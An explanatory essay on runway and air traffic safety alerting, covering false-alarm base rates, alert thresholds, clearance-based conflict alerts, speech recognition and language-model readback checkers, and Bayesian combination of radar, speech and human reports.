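An adviser that often raises false alarms causes the opposite problem, because people stop responding. The controllers at Haneda had learned to ignore their runway warning, and most conflict alerts in American towers are a nuisance. Even a well-engineered detector will produce mostly false alarms when dangerous events are very rare.

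Suppose that an airport handles a million landings and takeoffs over several years, and that 100 of them, or one in 10,000, involve a real runway conflict. Suppose also that an alarm detects 99% of these conflicts and sounds wrongly on 1% of the safe landings and takeoffs. Most people would call this alarm accurate.

true alarms = 100 × 0.99 = 99

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

chance that an alarm is true = 99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

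A controller who ignored every alarm would be right 99 times out of 100, so experience would make the alarm seem useless. Most alarms would be false because the 1% error rate applies to nearly a million safe movements, while the 99% detection rate applies to only 100 dangerous ones.

Designers can make an alarm more selective by raising its threshold, the amount of evidence it needs before sounding. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of cockpit traffic alerts, distinguishes the threshold from the system's sensitivity, or how well it separates real events from harmless ones. Raising the threshold without improving sensitivity reduces false alarms but causes more missed events, as in these invented settings for the same airport.

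| Setting | Real conflicts detected | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is true | Real conflicts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 99 | 9,999 | 1% | 1 |
| Medium threshold | 90 | 1,000 | 8% | 10 |
| High threshold | 70 | 100 | 41% | 30 |

With the high threshold, controllers can take the alarm seriously, but it misses 30 out of 100 conflicts, and controllers who have come to rely on it may miss them too. The low threshold catches almost all conflicts, but this helps only if controllers still respond to the alarm. The best setting therefore depends partly on how controllers will behave after a year of using the alarm.

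A second source of evidence can help without this trade-off. If a second detector had the same accuracy and made its mistakes independently of the first, both would flag about 98 real conflicts and 100 false ones. An alarm that required both detectors to agree would be correct about half the time and miss only two conflicts. This result depends on the mistakes being independent, which they would not be if both detectors used the same faulty radar track.

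Responding to an alarm can be right even if the alarm is nearly always false. In the first example, each true alarm comes with about 100 false ones, so responding is worthwhile if failing to respond to a real conflict does more than 100 times as much harm as a needless response. Sending a landing aircraft around uses some fuel and takes a few minutes, while a collision can kill everyone aboard. The same reasoning supports the rule on TCAS resolution advisories. This reasoning is harder to apply when the response is dangerous, like shutting down a healthy engine.

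### Reasons, raw data and wrong advice

The automated advisers in Skitka's experiments gave instructions without reasons. A language model can easily add an explanation, which might help an operator spot a mistake or might make the mistake more convincing.

There still seems to be little direct evidence from working controllers, pilots, drivers or plant operators on which of these happens. In 2022 the National Academies listed ways of conveying an AI system's confidence and the validity of its underlying data among the subjects that needed research. Bogg's finding that reasons helped curb excessive trust is encouraging, but it did not come from professionals at work.

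Professional experience alone probably won't stop people from following wrong automated advice. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong advice from a computer made radiologists at all levels of experience less accurate at reading mammograms.

Experiments on explained advice also need to measure acceptance of good and bad advice separately. Suppose that adding reasons raises people's acceptance of good advice from 80% to 90%, and of bad advice from 40% to 50%. If the adviser is right more than half the time, people's average accuracy will go up, so the explanations will look like a success even though people now catch less of the bad advice. The explanations have made people more likely to accept advice of either kind, but no better at telling the two apart, because the gap between the acceptance rates is still 40 percentage points.

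The case for showing raw data beside the advice is somewhat stronger, though indirect. In the written scenarios, which gave students both the computer's recommendation and the gauges, the general preference for the computer disappeared. But displaying the data is not enough. The 80 students had accurate gauges on the same screen as the aid, and the pilots had five other signs of an engine fire. In the scenarios, by contrast, students had to read both sources before choosing, knew how reliable each one was, and had nothing else to do.

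A designer could include the most relevant readings in the advice. For example, "Fire warning, engine 1. Exhaust temperature normal" would show a pilot the conflict in a few words. "Shut down engine 1 because its fire warning is active" sounds like an explanation but only repeats the signal that may be false. The software would have to select readings by a fixed rule, because showing only those that support its advice would be worse than giving no reasons.

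Another option is to ask people for their own judgement before showing them the advice, so that they have to look at the instruments first. But they may then rely on the advice too little. In laboratory experiments where people saw an aid's answer only after giving their own, they often ignored it when they would have done better to use it. Asking first also takes time, which rules it out for urgent warnings.

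A useful trial would give professionals the same advice in three forms (alone, with reasons, and with the relevant instrument readings) and report separately how often they accepted correct advice and how often they accepted wrong advice. The wrong advice would have to be rare, because an operator who has caught two mistakes in an hour will probably check the next recommendation, while one who has used the adviser for years without trouble may not.

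## Software that compares what was said with what the sensors show

People who are busy or who trust their automation may never compare what they hear with what their instruments show. Software can make the comparison for them if it has both in a form it can process. Surveillance systems already supply positions as numbers, but many clearances exist only as speech. At LaGuardia, the warning software had no access to either the landing clearance or the crossing clearance that conflicted with it.

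### Two alerts that use clearances

The standard runway alert at European airports works much like the one in ASDE-X, comparing tracks and warning when two are about to conflict. Two newer alerts also use clearances. Both depend on the controller entering each clearance into a computer, according to the European ATM Master Plan, the EU's programme for modernising air traffic control.

The *conflicting-clearance alert* checks each new clearance against earlier ones, using rules agreed for that airport. For example, a clearance to cross a runway conflicts with a clearance to land on it. The software also uses the positions of aircraft and vehicles, because the same two clearances can be dangerous or harmless depending on where everyone is. A truck can safely cross behind a jet that has already passed the crossing point.

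The *conformance alert* compares a track with the clearance for that aircraft or vehicle, and with the airport's standing procedures. If an aircraft is cleared only as far as a holding point but its track continues onto the runway, the software warns the controller. According to the European ATM Master Plan, the alert covers taxiways as well as runways.

The table shows what each alert could have detected in the two runway collisions, assuming that the controllers had entered every clearance promptly.

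| Alert | LaGuardia, 2026 | Haneda, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Track against track | Nothing when the controller cleared Truck 1, because it was standing still | Two aircraft about to use one runway, once the Dash 8 passed the holding point |
| Clearance against clearance | The conflict, as soon as the controller entered the crossing clearance | Nothing, because the controller gave no conflicting clearance |
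| Track against clearance | Nothing at first, because Truck 1 had permission to cross | The Dash 8 entering the runway without permission |

The conflicting-clearance alert is best at catching a controller's mistake, and can do so before anything moves. The conformance alert catches a driver's or pilot's mistake, but only after the vehicle or aircraft has started to deviate from its clearance. It would also have had an advantage at Haneda, where controllers ignored the runway warning partly because ordinary traffic set it off. A conformance alert does not go off when an aircraft enters the runway with permission.

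The software's weak point is that it relies on controllers to enter their clearances. If a controller enters a clearance before saying it, the software can warn of a conflict before anyone acts on the clearance. But a busy controller may speak first and enter the clearance later, or forget to enter it. The software can then miss a conflict or warn about an aircraft that is following the controller's instructions. The LaGuardia controller was handling two frequencies during an emergency, when a controller is most likely to fall behind on typing.

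The EU asked airports to introduce both alerts, according to the *Final Project Report* of the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the public-private partnership that develops Europe's air traffic technology. The European ATM Master Plan scheduled this for 2015 to 2021. A planned extension would also check for conflicting clearances on taxiways and around parking stands, but would still rely on what controllers enter.

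### Getting a clearance out of speech

Speech recognition could remove the need for typing. The German Aerospace Center has worked on this for years and led a European project called HAAWAII with the air navigation services of Britain and Iceland. The two services recorded more than 500 hours of radio traffic, according to *Better automatic speech recognition for safer air traffic control*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research information service.

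The software first turns the audio into words, then extracts the command, which consists of a call sign, an action, a value and a unit. "Descend flight level three four zero" becomes an instruction to a particular aircraft to descend to 34,000 feet. The second step is necessary because controllers can phrase the same command in several ways, and because a conflict alert can't use even a perfect transcript until the software has identified what the words permit the aircraft to do.

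Researchers usually measure the first step by the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words actually spoken

HAAWAII's coordinator, Hartmut Helmke, reported a word error rate under 5% for controllers and a command recognition rate above 85%. The project's final results, published by CORDIS, show word error rates below 3% for controllers in both countries. Pilots are harder to understand because their accents vary more and their radios are noisier. In one of the project's tests, the word error rate for pilots was about 10%, twice the rate for controllers.

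A speech recogniser with a low word error rate can still make mistakes in many messages. If it gets 5% of words wrong and its errors are independent, it will transcribe only about 60% (0.95¹⁰) of ten-word messages perfectly. The share of commands it recognises correctly can be higher, because many errors fall on words that don't affect the command, such as "good morning", but a single wrong digit can change the runway or the altitude.

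Surveillance data can help software recognise an unclear call sign by letting it choose the best match among the aircraft on the frequency. However, this makes the recognised clearance less useful as an independent check. In the near-collision over Japan in 2001, the trainee controller read out the wrong flight number. A recogniser that "corrected" the number to fit the traffic would have hidden the mistake from any software checking for it.

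Even fast speech recognition can detect a controller's mistake only after the controller has spoken. At LaGuardia, an alert three seconds after the crossing clearance would have come about five seconds before the controller first told Truck 1 to stop. If he had typed the clearance first, the software would have warned him before he spoke.

### Detecting a wrong readback

The HAAWAII team's main application was an assistant that listens to the controller and the pilot and warns when the readback is wrong. It extracts the commands from each message and compares them. If the controller says flight level 340 and the pilot repeats 350, the software raises an alert. The researchers combined rules of this kind with a machine-learning model trained on pairs of messages.

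Training the model was difficult because genuine errors are scarce. According to slides from the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the team checked about 2,000 exchanges from 7.7 hours of transcribed speech and found 87 readback errors. They then generated 129,000 artificial pairs, 79,000 of which contained one of eight kinds of error. This gave the model more training examples, but a model can also learn patterns that come from how the artificial errors were designed.

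The published results vary a great deal:

- On real recordings of Icelandic en-route traffic, the combined method detected 81% of readback errors.
- In a trial with six Icelandic controllers, who made difficult errors on purpose, it detected 80%, with a false alarm rate of 11%.
- The final results on CORDIS give 82% detection with a false alarm rate of 67%.
- The SESAR Joint Undertaking reports detection above 66% with false alarms below 50%, in offline exercises that used real data and five controllers.

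Some of this variation may come from the phrase "false alarm rate", which can mean either the share of correct readbacks that the software wrongly flags or the share of its alarms that are wrong. If software checking the 2,000 exchanges with 87 errors detected 80% of the errors and wrongly flagged 11% of the correct readbacks, it would produce about 70 true alarms and 210 false ones. Its false alarm rate would be 11% by the first definition and 75% by the second. The results of 11% and 67% could therefore describe similar performance. A controller would care more about the share of alarms that are wrong.

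Even with perfect speech recognition, a readback checker can't help when the readback is correct, as it was at Tenerife, Haneda and LaGuardia. At Washington it could have flagged that the readback left out the instruction to pass behind the jet, but only seconds remained before the collision.

### SCOPE: a language model that checks readbacks

Language models can handle phrasing that no rule covers. In *SCOPE*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined a language model with a much smaller classifier to check readbacks in Chinese. They cite the 2024 Haneda collision as part of their motivation, although the coast guard copilot repeated the instruction correctly. They also write in their abstract that faulty readbacks are implicated in about 80% of aviation incidents, but the survey they cite later in the paper gives that figure for all miscommunication.

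The system works in four steps:

1. The small classifier, trained on 2,456 exchanges, decides whether the reply is a readback at all and makes a first guess at whether it is correct, incorrect, incomplete or non-standard.
2. The software retrieves examples of each category, choosing ones in which the controller gave a similar instruction.
3. The language model, which has had no special training, works out the purpose and the important values of both messages and compares them.
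4. It gives a final category and an explanation, and a set of rules builds the readback that the pilot should have given.

In one exchange, a controller told flight 118 to turn to heading 330. The reply gave the heading as 30 and the flight as 1118. The classifier accepted the reply, probably because the two sentences were similar overall, but the language model detected both errors.

Given four examples of each category, the system put 91.05% of 1,140 test exchanges in the right one. The classifier alone got 87.02% right, and the language model without the classifier's guess got 73.77%. The combination helped most with incorrect readbacks, where accuracy rose from 72% to 91%. Text-matching rules written by hand scored about 26%, although they had to sort messages into five categories, which is harder than spotting an error.

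These results are promising for text, but the test material was unusually clean. Trained controllers had transcribed the real conversations used, so the system did not have to handle speech recognition errors. The researchers created the readback errors by altering correct readbacks. More than 40% of the test exchanges contained a faulty or non-standard readback, compared with about 4% in the HAAWAII sample, so the overall accuracy is a poor guide to how often the system would disturb a controller.

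Deng and colleagues also report that the system corrected 96.63% of faulty readbacks. They calculated this from 284 incorrect readbacks, but the test set contained only 268. The percentage therefore seems to cover the readbacks that the system flagged, leaving out any errors it missed.

Speed is another obstacle. The researchers have not run the system live. A smaller language model took 3.17 seconds per exchange on a single graphics processor, with 88.07% accuracy. Deng and colleagues compare this with the average of 4.7 seconds an aircraft takes to respond to an instruction. That leaves the controller about 1.5 seconds, minus the time needed for speech recognition, to read the alert and radio a correction. The delay matters for a truck at the edge of a runway, but hardly at all for a climb that takes several minutes.

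### V2TATC: matching voices to tracks

Brusset, Petit and colleagues (2026), in *V2TATC*, tried to compare messages directly with aircraft movements, whereas SCOPE compares one message with another. They collected recordings from eight radio frequencies around San Francisco over four days in February 2026, along with the ADS-B tracks of aircraft in the area. Software transcribed the recordings, looked for call signs and paired each message with the matching aircraft, producing 52,285 pairs.

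One neural network turns a radio message into a list of numbers, and another does the same for about six minutes of an aircraft's track. Further training adjusts both lists so that a message and its own track end up similar, while mismatched pairs end up far apart. For each message, the training tries to reduce

loss = −log [exp(s ÷ τ) ÷ sum of exp(sⱼ ÷ τ) over all tracks in the batch]

where s is the message's similarity to the right track, sⱼ is its similarity to each track in turn, and τ controls how sharply the model separates close candidates. The researchers' model settled at τ = 0.04. At that setting, a track with a similarity of 0.8 counts about 12 times as much as one with 0.7.

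Given a message and 5,229 possible tracks, the model ranked the correct track first 23.5% of the time and in the top ten 72.6% of the time. Random guessing would rank it first 0.02% of the time, so the model has clearly learned something about how controllers' words relate to what aircraft do. It most often confused aircraft of the same airline in the same sector, which would be receiving similar instructions.

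The researchers suggest that a poor match between a message and a track could reveal that a pilot has not complied, but they did not test this. The current scores are too low for this use. Software that raised an alarm whenever the correct track ranked outside the top ten would have done so for 27% of the messages in the test, nearly all of them presumably routine. Matching would be easier in live use, with perhaps dozens of aircraft to choose from instead of thousands. But a controller would also want to know about an aircraft that climbs to 6,000 feet after being told to climb to 5,000, and its track would be very similar to the correct one.

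The timing would also need to change. The tracks had a new position about every 27 seconds, which is longer than the time between Truck 1's clearance and the collision. Each track included four positions recorded after the message, so a live version using the same data would have to wait nearly two minutes before judging whether the pilot had complied.

For a conformance alert, it seems better to extract the altitude or runway from the message and compare it with the track by a fixed rule, because a controller can then see why the alert sounded. Brusset and colleagues' approach looks more useful for tasks where a slightly wrong match does little harm, such as letting a controller click on an aircraft and hear its recent messages.

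### Safety checks at airports without a tower

At a small airport without a control tower, pilots coordinate by announcing their positions on a shared frequency. Nobody is assigned to compare the announcements with one another, so software that does this might be especially useful. *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports* (Darrell, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) used language models to judge whether traffic at Half Moon Bay, California, was safe.

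The researchers wrote 100 artificial scenarios based on known types of incident, and experienced pilots checked them. Six served as examples for the models, and the other 94 were used for testing. Of those 94, 63 were dangerous and 31 were normal. The models received a transcript of the radio calls and a weather report, but no tracks. The table gives counts for each model's best run, calculated from the published percentages.

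| Model | Dangerous scenarios missed, out of 63 | False alarms, out of 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 10 |

The best results are impressive, and a small model that can run on a local computer did as well as the large commercial ones. But the researchers tried six ways of prompting each model and picked the best run using the same test scenarios, which inflates the results. Performance also depended heavily on the prompt. Mistral-7B missed nearly all of the dangerous scenarios when its prompt included examples and instructions to reason step by step.

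Some scenarios may also have been too easy. In the published sample, one pilot announces a "traffic conflict" and the other a "near midair". A model could classify that scenario from those words without working out where either aircraft was. A harder test would use calls that all sound normal but could not all be true.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, received the radio calls, weather, aircraft tracks and a chart together for one real recording. It correctly identified that an aircraft had turned in front of another already on final approach. The pilots had resolved the conflict themselves by radio, and the analysis took place after the flight.

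In the published transcript of that recording, one aircraft reports that it is six miles from the runway and, 33 seconds later, ten miles from it, although it was supposedly flying towards the airport. The transcript probably combines two aircraft under one call sign, perhaps because the researchers replaced the real call signs before publication. The model's analysis doesn't mention the contradiction. A program that compared each reported distance with the aircraft's track would have found it.

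Darrell and colleagues propose the method for reviewing flights afterwards and say it may be too slow and demanding for continuous use in the air. Reviewing recordings is a sensible place to start, because a false alarm then takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time and cannot distract a pilot who is about to land.

### Combining the evidence by probability

Rules work well when the evidence is clear. If software detects that one controller has cleared a jet to land and a truck to cross the same runway, it can raise an alert without calculating probabilities. The right response is harder to determine when the speech recogniser may have made an error and the radar may have missed something. One method is to estimate how much each piece of evidence should change the probability of danger.

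The method, which comes from Bayes' theorem, uses odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p ÷ (1 − p). For each source, the software needs a *likelihood ratio*:

likelihood ratio = chance of this evidence if the runway is occupied ÷ chance of it if the runway is clear

A ratio above 1 makes it more likely that the runway is occupied, and a ratio below 1 makes it less likely. If the sources make their mistakes independently,

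posterior odds = prior odds × first likelihood ratio × second likelihood ratio

Suppose a jet is approaching and, before any other evidence arrives, the probability that a vehicle is on the runway is 0.001. The speech recogniser then reports a clearance to cross. The probability of such a report is 0.9 if a vehicle is on the runway and 0.005 if the runway is clear. The radar shows no vehicle, which happens with probability 0.98 when the runway is clear.

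An empty radar display is weaker evidence that no vehicle is there if radar often misses vehicles. The table compares miss rates of 2% and 30%. The higher rate might apply when vehicles are close together, as they were at LaGuardia.

| Step | Radar misses 2% | Radar misses 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Ratio for the clearance, 0.9 ÷ 0.005 | 180 | 180 |
| Ratio for the empty display | 0.02 ÷ 0.98 = 0.020 | 0.30 ÷ 0.98 = 0.306 |
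| Posterior odds | 0.0037 | 0.055 |
| Probability that the runway is occupied | About 0.4% | About 5% |

The software also needs a threshold for raising an alert, which depends on how much worse a missed conflict is than a false alarm. If a missed conflict is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the software should raise an alert when the probability of a conflict exceeds about 1%. It should therefore raise an alert in the second case but not in the first, even though the recogniser transcribed the same words and the display showed the same empty runway in both.

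In this example, the alert switches on once radar misses more than about 5% of vehicles. It also depends on how often the recogniser reports a crossing clearance when the runway is clear. With a radar miss rate of 30%, raising that rate from 0.5% to 3% would switch the alert off again. Designers can estimate both rates from recordings. The prior is harder to estimate because real conflicts are rare and the risk changes with the traffic, so it makes sense to check that the alert behaves reasonably over a range of priors.

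### Turning a person's report into a probability

Likelihood ratios can also represent what people report in ordinary language. Nisar Ahmed, Eric Sample and Mark Campbell did this in *Bayesian Multicategorical Soft Data Fusion for Human–Robot Collaboration* (2013), where a robot searched for hidden targets with its own sensors while a person described where the targets seemed to be.

A phrase like "near the wall" has no exact boundary, so the researchers modelled how likely a person would be to choose each phrase for a target at each position. They used a function called softmax:

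probability of phrase k at position x = exp(aₖ·x + bₖ) ÷ sum of exp(aⱼ·x + bⱼ) over all the phrases

The numbers a and b for each phrase describe where people tend to use it and how abruptly it stops applying. A person might be almost certain to call something "near" at one metre, about as likely as not at three and very unlikely at ten. When the person says "near", the software multiplies its existing map of probabilities by these values, as it would for a sensor reading. The experiments with real robots showed that people's descriptions could add a lot of useful information to the search.

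The same idea would suit an airport without a tower, where a pilot who announces a "two-mile final" may be anywhere from perhaps one and a half to three miles out. Software could treat the call as a rough measurement and check whether the aircraft's track fits it.

The calculation also shows when a report is weak evidence, however confident the person sounds. The helicopter instructor at Washington said "traffic in sight", but the likelihood ratio of that report as evidence that he had found the right jet was close to 1, because he would have said it whichever jet he was watching. If he had described the jet's position and direction, the controller could have checked the description.

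Ahmed and his colleagues worked with cooperative people and a limited set of phrases. Speech on a radio frequency is much less orderly, and a pilot's choice of words can depend on workload, habit and what the controller has just asked.

### Counting one source twice

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the sources are independent, and sources that look separate often depend on each other. Suppose the recogniser hears a crossing clearance and automatically enters it in the airport's electronic record. If the alert software reads both the transcript and the record, it may count the clearance twice, multiplying the odds by 180 each time. In the example with the 2% radar miss rate, this double counting raises the probability that the runway is occupied from 0.4% to about 40% without any new evidence.

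Counting two displays fed by the same radar as separate evidence can also make a runway look safer than it is. If the radar misses a truck, both displays will be empty. With the 30% miss rate, counting them separately would cut the estimated probability that the runway is occupied from 5% to less than 2%.

The solution is to work out how much the second source adds once the first is known. An exact copy adds nothing, so its ratio is 1. A pilot's readback adds some information because it can confirm that the recogniser heard the controller correctly, but it repeats any mistake the controller made. If designers don't know how far two position estimates overlap, they can use covariance intersection, which combines the estimates using weights that add up to one. Feeding in the same estimate twice then leaves it unchanged, but the method is too cautious when the sources are independent.

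When several language-model agents agree, it is easy to overlook that they may all be relying on the same faulty input. Deng and colleagues mention a system by Semih Sadak (2026) that uses Bayesian inference to combine four language-model agents that look for communication errors. It can be useful for each agent to look for something different, but if all four read the same transcript, a misheard runway number may mislead them all. Their agreement should then count for much less than agreement among four separate reports.

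### When silence means nothing

An empty display is evidence that a runway is clear only if the radar would have shown a vehicle there. If the radar does not cover that part of the runway, the display will be empty whether or not a vehicle is there. The likelihood ratio is 1, so in the example the probability that the runway is occupied stays at the 15% it reached after the crossing clearance. Software that kept using the normal miss rate of 2% would cut that probability to 0.4% and raise no alert.

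The same applies to speech. In the example, not hearing a crossing clearance should cut the odds that the runway is occupied by a factor of about ten, but only if the recogniser could pick up speech on the frequency. When two transmissions overlap, the software should treat the missing words as unknown. Otherwise it will count them as evidence that nothing important was said, even though the blocked message may have been important.

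Some multimodal models, which process several kinds of data together, are designed on the assumption that every input will be present, and their performance can drop sharply when one is missing (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *AviationLMM*, proposes a model that would combine radio, radar, video and other data. It suggests leaving out some inputs during training and giving less weight to unreliable ones, but reports no test results.

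Designers also need to know when a sensor has become too poor to rely on. In *Relating Sensor Degradation to Vehicle Situational Awareness for Autonomous Air Vehicle Certification*, Costello and Xu simulated an aircraft that used several sensors to track a threat. They gradually made the sensors worse, measured the error in the combined track, and asked experts how large the error could get before the track was unsafe to act on. This gives certification officials a limit they can test, although it applies only to that scenario.

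At an airport, software can use radio calls to help estimate the radar's miss rate. At LaGuardia, software that correctly interpreted "Truck 1 and company" could have raised that estimate before calculating how much to rely on the display. In the example, raising the estimate from 2% to 30% triggers the alert.
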